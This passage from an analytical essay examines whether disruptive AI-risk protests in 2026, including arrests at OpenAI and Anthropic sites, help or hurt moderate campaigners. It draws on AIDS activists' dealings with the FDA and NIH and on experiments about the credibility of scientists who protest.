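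Four days before Kaufmyn went to jail, more than 30 students entered the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. They unfurled a banner that read "Stop Stealing Our Future" and stayed for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry, according to Wilkins. The climate group Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT, which opposes OpenAI, organized the protest. One student spoke about jobs, drinking water and technology companies' influence on elections, but the report quotes no one on extinction.

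The next arrests came on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading in the largest stock-market debut ever. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reported that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September. Some called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Police arrested about four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors, and planned to release them with a ticket and a court date, according to Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026).

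On the same day in New York, police arrested at least four people who had rushed to block the doors of the Nasdaq site in Times Square. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* that the group behind that protest, Stop Funding Billionaires, objected that workers' retirement funds would bear the losses if Anthropic's shares fell. Someone who read only that police had arrested anti-Anthropic protesters in two cities could easily assume they all wanted the same thing.

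### Little sign of backfire

Kaufmyn's case met some of the conditions for backfire. The defendant was an elderly retired teacher who had hurt nobody, and she had said before the trial that she was prepared to go to jail if it helped spread the group's warnings. The potential audience was also large, since most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies.

The injustice was much less obvious because the police had offered the protesters a place to continue a few feet away, a jury had heard the evidence, and the sentence was short. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, welcomed the verdict as a rejection of the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Her statement resembles the official accounts that Hess and Martin describe, because it presents the protesters as the danger. Sitting in front of a locked door is less dangerous than her phrase suggests, but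 a chained exit could be a real hazard in a fire, so her account has some basis.

*AI Safety Protester Jailed* (Khan, 2026) reports that the Human Rights Research Center condemned the imprisonment and called for the protection of peaceful protest, but a statement from a human rights organization does not amount to public outrage. About 20 people came to the press conference where Stop AI announced the sentence, and Gazetteer SF noted that the group was struggling to gain traction in San Francisco despite growing public concern about AI.

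The jailing probably doesn't explain the higher turnout at Anthropic in November. Coxon's resignation had drawn wide attention to AI risk in the meantime, and the stock-market debut gave people a reason to protest that day. If outrage about Kaufmyn had been the main cause, the August crowd would probably have been larger.

News of the jailing may still have helped one moderate group reach an audience. Democracy Now!, an American news program, introduced a segment with Kaufmyn's story and interviewed Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which organizes no demonstrations. Viewers could see a protester who had gone to jail and a campaigner with a lawful way to act on the same fear. This would be a positive radical flank effect if the jailing helped bring about the interview, but the program might well have interviewed Leahy anyway, because AI was already a major news story.

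The Washington arrests were even less likely to win sympathy that moderates on AI risk could use. Anyone moved by the students' arrest would have heard mainly about jobs and water, and would more naturally join Sunrise Movement than PauseAI. Police also arrested the protesters at Anthropic for openly blocking a door, a minor offense with a minor penalty. Both groups wanted publicity, but the police treated them mildly, which gave reporters little to write about beyond the arrests.

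A light sentence may therefore serve the authorities better than a heavy one in terms of public sympathy, but it deters less. Reichstadter spent time in jail in 2025 and blocked another company's doors a year later.

### Costs for lawful groups

No government appears to have banned or prosecuted a lawful group that campaigns on AI risk. The court ordered Kaufmyn to stay away from OpenAI, but PauseAI can still demonstrate on the public sidewalk outside. The clearest harm to lawful groups has been stigma, which came more from the firebombing of Altman's home than from the authorities' actions. Holly Elmore told Goldman that she was traveling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when reporters began asking her about the attack. She said she felt "really smeared" by the connection. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said its members worried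 too.

Surveillance could become a larger problem. In December 2025, a police intelligence center in Philadelphia warned other agencies that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking AI data centers. Its list of warning signs included vandalism, but also calls for boycotts and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills", according to The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026). The US Constitution protects boycotts and complaints about bills. A police spokesperson replied that such assessments are not meant to present lawful activity as criminal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) could not independently verify the document, in which the center also acknowledged that it had no specific information about planned attacks near the city.

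The bulletin is an example of spillover because it treats ordinary criticism as a possible sign of violence. But it isn't clear that radicals on AI risk caused it. The center wrote it before the firebombing, and the posts it quoted came from anarchists, white supremacists and anonymous internet users who were angry about data centers. One post was a call for a "Butlerian Jihad", a revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. People who oppose a local data center therefore have more reason to worry about this surveillance than PauseAI does.

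That could change if police use broader categories. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* describes an assessment in which New York City's counterterrorism bureau warned of both "large-scale protests" and "anti-tech violent extremist activity". Civil liberties advocates fear that the label will cover a wide range of political views. A police analyst using such a broad label might put a peaceful march for an AI treaty in the same file as an arson threat.

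The damage from surveillance is hard to measure because people who stay away from a protest out of fear rarely tell anyone. A lawful group could ask former volunteers why they left, or compare sign-ups before and after news of police monitoring. Without such data, no one can say whether surveillance has already reduced support for AI groups.

Stop AI may unintentionally draw police attention to moderates. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that the group was beginning to shift its focus from AI companies to the legislators in San Francisco's City Hall. If its members keep blocking doors while also meeting the officials whom lawful groups lobby, those officials and the police will find it harder to distinguish Stop AI from the lawful groups.

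## Technical issues and the authority of experts

Most voters, and most of the officials whom Stop AI and the lawful groups want to persuade, can't judge for themselves whether AI could cause human extinction. They have to rely partly on their opinion of the people who warn them, and radicals may change that opinion.

### Judging an argument by who makes it

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo explained this reliance in their elaboration likelihood model. People who are willing and able to think about a message judge it mainly by its arguments, while those who lack the interest or the knowledge rely more on cues, such as the speaker's job title. In a 1981 experiment, students heard a proposal to make final-year students pass a major exam. Students who thought their university might introduce the exam the next year responded mainly to the quality of the arguments. Those who thought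 it was ten years away responded mainly to whether a professor's commission or a high school class had written the proposal.

That experiment varied how much students cared. Complexity limits how well people can follow the arguments, even if they care a great deal. A simple equation shows what this could mean for moderates:

belief = wA + (1 − w)C

Suppose that a person's belief in the moderates' position is a weighted average of two scores from 0 to 100: how strong the moderates' arguments seem to someone who understands them, and how credible the moderates themselves seem. An expert might give the arguments a weight of 0.8 and credibility 0.2, while a layperson does the reverse. If a blockade lowers the moderates' credibility by 20 points, the expert's belief falls by 4 points and the layperson's by 16. If the blockade makes the moderates look more credible instead, the layperson's belief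 also rises four times as much as the expert's. Complexity therefore makes the effect larger by making people rely more on credibility, but the direction depends on whether radicals raise or lower the moderates' credibility.

Association with radicals would lower experts' credibility. A legislator who has just read about activists chained to a door may take an AI researcher less seriously when she testifies the next day. But if the legislator contrasts her with the activists, her data and limited request would make her more credible. Experts can also lend credibility to radicals. When Stuart Russell appeared as an expert witness at Wynd Kaufmyn's trial, some onlookers may have concluded that her fears had a scientific basis, though the jury still convicted her.

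Complexity also affects where governments make decisions. A legislature can pass a broad law after a public fight, but scientists and civil servants usually settle the details of a drug trial or a safety test in committees. Protesters can pressure a committee into meeting them, but they can't advise it on which dose to test, or how to measure whether an AI model deceives its users, unless they or their moderate allies have learned enough about the subject.

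No published experiment appears to have compared radical flank effects on a simple issue with those on a technical one. The best evidence comes from the history of AIDS activism and from experiments about scientists who protest.

### AIDS activists and the Food and Drug Administration

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) combined disruptive protest with technical expertise. According to *Impure Science*, Epstein's (1996) history of the politics of AIDS research, the New York chapter had a budget of $300,000 by the end of 1988, and more than 150 members came to its weekly meetings. In a survey of 413 members, 35 percent had done some postgraduate study.

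ACT UP's main target in 1987 and 1988 was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug. Activists accused it of withholding drugs that dying people were willing to risk taking. "Buyers clubs" had already begun to import unapproved drugs and sell them to patients. In July 1988 the FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, told a hostile audience of 1,000 at a health conference in Boston that patients could now import small quantities of these drugs for personal use.

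That did not satisfy the activists. On October 11, more than 1,000 people demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, some of them lying on the ground with mock tombstones, and police arrested 200. The New York chapter had written a 35-page handbook on drug approval to prepare its members. At a meeting with FDA officials two weeks later, a small group of activists raised a few priorities they had chosen and studied in advance. David Barr, a lawyer in the group, later said the demonstration "was theater and we knew it was theater."

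Most of the leading treatment activists started with little scientific training. Mark Harrington was writing scripts for a film company when he joined ACT UP. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Iris Long, who had worked for 20 years as a pharmaceutical chemist, taught new recruits. In San Francisco, Brenda Lein took home a foot-high stack of papers on one drug and read it about ten times before it made sense to her.

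AIDS activists' early efforts did not always impress researchers. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that the first lecture his committee heard from Harrington was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) reports that Richman later called Harrington a "very sophisticated important contributor". Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's AIDS research program, said that some activists had no idea what they were talking about and that others were brilliant, more so than some of the scientists.

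### Seats on the committees that designed trials

Activists soon realized that faster approval would achieve little if there were few good drugs to approve. They turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for a national network of AIDS drug trials. Harrington complained that the network spent most of its money on trials of drugs against the virus itself and neglected the infections that killed many patients. He and his colleagues wanted seats on the committees that decided which trials to fund.

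The NIH campaign was harder to explain to outsiders. John James, who edited the newsletter AIDS Treatment News, wrote that the public could easily picture the FDA as a villain keeping drugs from patients. NIH issues depended on scientific judgments, so most people could not tell whether the criticisms had merit.

On May 21, 1990, about 1,000 people demonstrated at NIH headquarters. They occupied the office of Daniel Hoth, who ran the trial network under Fauci, and police arrested 82 of them. After a yearlong campaign that included this protest, Fauci opened all the network's meetings and gave each of 22 community representatives a regular seat on one of its committees. In return, he wanted the activists to tone down their rhetoric. According to *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context*, a history of American HIV policy, ACT UP's confrontations led to regulatory changes that sped up drug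 approval by at least two years.

Scholars disagree about whether protest or expertise mattered more. *Virtual diversity* argues that the activists would have failed if they had not learned enough science to propose workable new trial designs. On this view, protest may only have persuaded scientists to look at the activists' claims. The order of events suggests that expertise alone was not enough either. By 1989 Fauci considered Harrington and his colleague Jim Eigo smart enough to understand the science, but when Hoth raised the idea of admitting them, the researchers on the committees balked. Fauci overruled the researchers only after another year of pressure. No one can know whether he would have done so without the protests.

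The activists also had a good case. In *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, Fauci recalls that the rigid rules for trials had worked well for other diseases but suited HIV poorly, "and the activists knew it." Disruption might have hurt them more if researchers had found their proposals unsound.

### How the activists became credible

Epstein describes how activists, besides learning the vocabulary, presented themselves as the voice of patients, whose cooperation researchers needed. A trial fails if too few people enroll or if participants secretly take other drugs. Martin Delaney, who led the patient group Project Inform, told infectious disease specialists in 1988 that patients were already bribing their way into trials and sharing pills to reduce the risk of getting only a placebo. He said that restricting access to drugs "is itself destroying our ability to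 conduct clinical research."

Delaney's argument was persuasive because it was about the quality of research as well as patients' rights. Activists made a similar case for admitting women, drug users and people of color to trials. They argued that it was fairer to give everyone a chance at a new drug, and that the results would apply to more of the people who would eventually take it.

AIDS activists also joined a dispute that doctors had started. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a professor of medicine at Yale, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use very similar patients to get clean results, from "pragmatic" ones, which include the varied patients doctors actually treat. Terry Sutton, an activist at risk of going blind from an infection, could not join a trial of a promising drug because he had already taken a different one. ACT UP could present his exclusion as the result of a method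 that some respected doctors already criticized. With those doctors and some statisticians on their side, activists won broader entry rules for trials.

ACT UP was an unusual radical flank because its radicals and negotiators were often the same people. Before the NIH protest, ACT UP member Peter Staley suggested having dinner with Fauci to warn him about it. Fauci later told the New York Times that he was surprised to hear "irrational" language in the street from people he had worked with in meetings, but he kept working with them.

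This seems to conflict with the Austrian experiment, in which moderates gained most when they distanced themselves from radicals. The difference may be that Fauci knew the activists personally and had seen how they behaved in meetings, while a member of the public who saw only the mock tombstones had not. Organizational separation may therefore matter less with officials who deal with a group regularly than with the public.

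### The split in ACT UP

As some activists became experts, they grew apart from the rest of the movement. The sociologist Gilbert Elbaz called them "lay experts", as opposed to the "lay lay" activists who had not learned the science. The lay experts were mostly white, well-educated gay men, and they had much easier access to officials than other activists. Women in ACT UP had to stage a sit-in at Hoth's office to get a single meeting about how trials treated women.

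Some members of the New York chapter then proposed a six-month moratorium on meetings with government officials. Harrington could not believe that part of the group wanted to give up seats it had demanded for years. He and most of the chapter's treatment committee left to form a smaller and more exclusive organization, the Treatment Action Group. The San Francisco chapter split too, partly over whether to focus on new drugs or also challenge inequality in the wider health care system.

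Many of the activists who worked with researchers had once criticized the demand for clean data. As hopes for a quick cure faded, several leaders among them came to favor stricter trials because they wanted to know for certain which drugs worked. Other activists accused them of losing touch with patients. Epstein finds little or no evidence that officials had fundamentally co-opted the activists on the committees, but he thinks these activists could hardly have served there without moving closer to the researchers' worldview.

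After the split, the movement had both a moderate organization with technical expertise, the Treatment Action Group, and a more confrontational one, ACT UP. That would have been a better test of the radical flank effect, but Epstein's history does not measure whether ACT UP's later protests helped the Treatment Action Group.

### Conditions that AI risk lacks

Several circumstances favored the AIDS activists, and a single case can't show which of them were necessary.

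| Condition | How it helped AIDS activists |
|---|---|
| A visible death toll | Officials could not dismiss the danger as speculative, and patients had little to lose |
| Control over something researchers needed | Trials depended on patients to enroll and follow the rules |
| Firsthand knowledge | Patients knew how people in trials really behaved |
| An organized community | Gay communities already had publications, money and many educated professionals |
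| A dispute among experts | Some doctors and statisticians already wanted more flexible trials |
| Allies among opponents of regulation | Conservatives also wanted the FDA to approve drugs faster |

The most obvious difference from AI risk is that people were dying. Young explained his decision on imports by saying that people were going to die and that he would not be the commissioner who robbed them of hope. No official responsible for AI faces similar pressure, because the catastrophe that activists fear has not happened. Activists who warn of extinction speak for everyone who might die, but no group of victims has asked them to do so.

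The AIDS activists also wanted the government to loosen its rules on drugs, at least at first, and drug companies stood to gain from faster approval. Campaigners on AI risk want governments to impose restrictions that would lose the industry money. They can expect more organized opposition than ACT UP met over drug approval, and less help from people who dislike regulation.

AI companies need skilled researchers. If enough of those researchers shared the activists' fears, they could withhold their work, much as patients could refuse to join a clinical trial. That makes the opinions of people inside the field unusually important to AI activists.

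### When scientists protest

Research on whether scientists lose credibility by becoming activists has mostly focused on climate and environmental science. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in the United States. In the first, 491 people read profiles of one scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and another who gave public lectures and spoke to the media. They rated the activist 0.15 standard deviations lower on competence and slightly more hypocritical, but agreed with both scientists' comments about equally.

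The second experiment, with 636 people, compared two scientists. Police had arrested one for trying to block a train, while the other taught and did research.

| Average rating | Scientist who taught and did research | Scientist arrested at a protest | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scientist's expertise | 6.24 | 5.42 | −0.63 |
| Credibility of the findings | 8.15 | 6.71 | −0.54 |
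| Trust in the scientist's field | 5.52 | 5.13 | −0.25 |
| Intention to act on the findings | 6.99 | 6.31 | −0.23 |

The third row matters most for moderates, because it suggests that one scientist's arrest can make people trust the scientist's colleagues less. But the comparison probably exaggerates the harm done by civil disobedience. Only the non-activist scientist's profile mentioned lectures, teaching and openly answering questions with "evidence-based information". Each participant also read both profiles, which made the contrast easy to notice.

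Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, found no such harm in a larger study. Their 2,856 American participants read a news article about a protest against offshore drilling, either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. An environmental scientist took part in the protest, endorsed it or did not appear in the article. Trust in environmental scientists in general was about the same in all three cases, and the statistical evidence for no effect was very strong. The evidence about the individual scientist was weaker, but if anything, people seemed to trust him slightly more when he took part than when he only endorsed the protest.

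The two studies used different baselines, as did the American and French experiments on radical tactics. Everyone in Dablander's study read about a protest, so it can't show whether protest itself lowers trust in scientists. The researchers did find moderate evidence that a blockade lowers trust in environmental scientists no more than a march does. Together, the studies suggest that a scientist who is arrested loses some credibility compared with one who stays in the laboratory, and that other scientists lose little, if any.

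Dablander and colleagues also tested whether experts lend credibility to activists, and found little evidence that they do. A scientist's support did not make people more favorable to the protesters, more opposed to drilling or more generous to environmental charities. Perhaps this is because most Americans already have firm views on drilling. An expert's support could matter more on a less familiar issue.

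The losses in the second experiment by Thürmer and colleagues were larger among people who trusted science less and among people politically further to the right. Participants who described themselves as activists trusted the field almost as much after reading about the arrest, while trust among other participants fell from 5.32 to 4.76. The researchers also describe an earlier survey from around the time of the 2017 March for Science, in which liberals' attitudes to scientists became more positive and conservatives' more negative. A scientist's arrest might divide people less on an issue without clear party lines, such as AI risk.

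What scientists ask for may also matter. Thürmer and colleagues report that in *Controversy matters* (2017), a climate scientist gained credibility by suggesting education campaigns, but lost this gain when recommending regulation. *A little bit of activism increases trust in climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 Dutch people read about planting more greenery in gardens, which few people oppose. An international ban on superintelligence is much more controversial, so the Dutch result may not apply to scientists who demand one.

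All these experiments measured public opinion. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, notes that scientists can also lose credibility with other scientists, who may doubt that an activist can still produce objective work. For a moderate group that needs to join a technical committee, the opinions of other experts could matter more than those of the public. No one seems to have run a similar experiment on AI researchers.

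### Experts on both sides of AI risk

Many of the strongest critics of AI companies are experts, and some have worked for the companies they criticize. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September with a warning about extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk. Weeks later David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

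On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who helped pioneer deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, published the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many employees followed his advice, the companies would lose skilled staff, but also some of the people most likely to object to a dangerous decision.

Someone who dismisses a warning from Stop AI may listen to the same warning from a person who helped build the technology. Resigning can also require sacrifice, which makes the warning look more sincere. But Coxon has since stood among the protesters outside Anthropic on a day when police arrested people for blocking its doors. Onlookers could take his presence as a reason to respect the blockaders or to doubt him.

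A much more varied group of critics signed a statement of November 18, 2026, organized by the Center for AI Safety. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company," arguing that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also criticized the company for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By November 24 the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

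The list of signers is an impressive but ambiguous cue. They ranged from AI safety researchers to accelerationists, so they can't all have wanted the same policy. Signing shows that someone distrusts Anthropic's conduct, but not that they expect extinction or support a pause. Signers who are experts in psychology or physics are also not necessarily experts in AI.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), three other experts, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defense of the status quo. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organizations. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility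 that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. Instead of a ban, they recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

A legislator who relies on credentials will find qualified experts on several sides of the debate over AI risk. She might choose the experts who share her politics, or decide that the subject is too uncertain to act on. AIDS activists were able to use a dispute among experts because some doctors already wanted the kind of trial the activists were proposing. Moderates on AI risk could look for similar areas of agreement. For example, people who disagree about the risk of extinction may still agree that companies should report serious incidents, so a group can ask for this without first settling the larger dispute.

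### Does activism cost AI safety its credibility and access?

Some people who work on AI risk think that even lawful protest does harm. *Don't associate AI Safety with activism*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, praises PauseAI's members and agrees with their goal, but argues that their work makes the public trust arguments about AI safety less. According to the post, people increasingly associate activists with attacks on art, blocked roads and dishonesty. PauseAI does none of these things, the post says, but its slogans and style resemble those of groups that do. The post offers no data, and one commenter found its analysis too shallow to change their mind. Research that Thürmer and colleagues cite does support the post's premise, finding that people tend to see activists as militant and self-righteous. It is less clear whether people also come to see researchers who don't protest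 this way.

Safety researchers also need companies to let them examine models, and policy groups need officials to meet with them. If companies or officials begin to associate safety with blockades, moderates could lose relationships that took years to build. *You're an AI expert, not an influencer* makes a similar point about experts who post political opinions online. An AI company can use an expert's partisan post about an unrelated issue to persuade politicians on the other side to ignore what that expert says about AI risk, and perhaps what other researchers say too.

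Defenders of protest reply that companies and officials have little reason to cooperate without outside pressure. A company the public distrusts may invite independent testers in to improve its reputation. Defenders also point to animal advocacy, where radical vegans seem to help milder groups gain access to institutions. Some add that it confuses the public when people who warn about a dangerous technology take jobs at the companies building it.

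There is some indirect evidence for both sides. ACT UP kept its access to Fauci after occupying his deputy's office, although its members had expertise and influence over patients that PauseAI lacks. PauseAI volunteers in Australia, including a mathematics teacher with no political connections, have obtained meetings with politicians by writing to them, so being an activist evidently doesn't always prevent access. On the other hand, the anger of some large funders at PauseAI US, if the commenter who described it was right, suggests that informed insiders can penalize a group for another's behavior. Nobody appears to have published a case in which a company or official cut off a researcher because of someone else's protest. Such decisions would often stay private, so a confidential survey of company staff and legislative aides would be more informative than a search for public cases.

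Another objection is that activism harms activists' thinking. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that people who push for radical policies often become sloppy and repeat slogans, while moderates spend their time persuading well-informed employees of AI companies, who notice bad arguments. He adds that this alone is not a strong reason to think moderates are right. Critics answered that befriending company employees, or hoping for jobs like theirs, makes it harder to see when those companies do wrong. The AIDS activists' change of mind about clean data fits either view, since they may have learned why strict trials were useful or absorbed the attitudes of the researchers around them.

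Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that useful AI policies keep changing because the technology does. A rule about the computing power used in training, for example, becomes less useful if companies improve their models in other ways. Experts can revise a proposal in weeks, but a mass movement that has taught its supporters one demand can't easily replace it. ACT UP's experience partly supports this. The group moved from drug approval to trial design, but Harrington struggled to explain the new issues even to other AIDS activists, and the people who mastered them eventually left.

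Leaving a technical issue to experts is dangerous because the public may express its anger in other ways. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a technical community raised the alarm about AI before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety into political action. In its account, people outside that community celebrated the attack on Sam Altman's home, while AI safety insiders condemned it. A larger lawful movement might have given some of those people something better to support, but it would also have needed demands that non-experts could understand.
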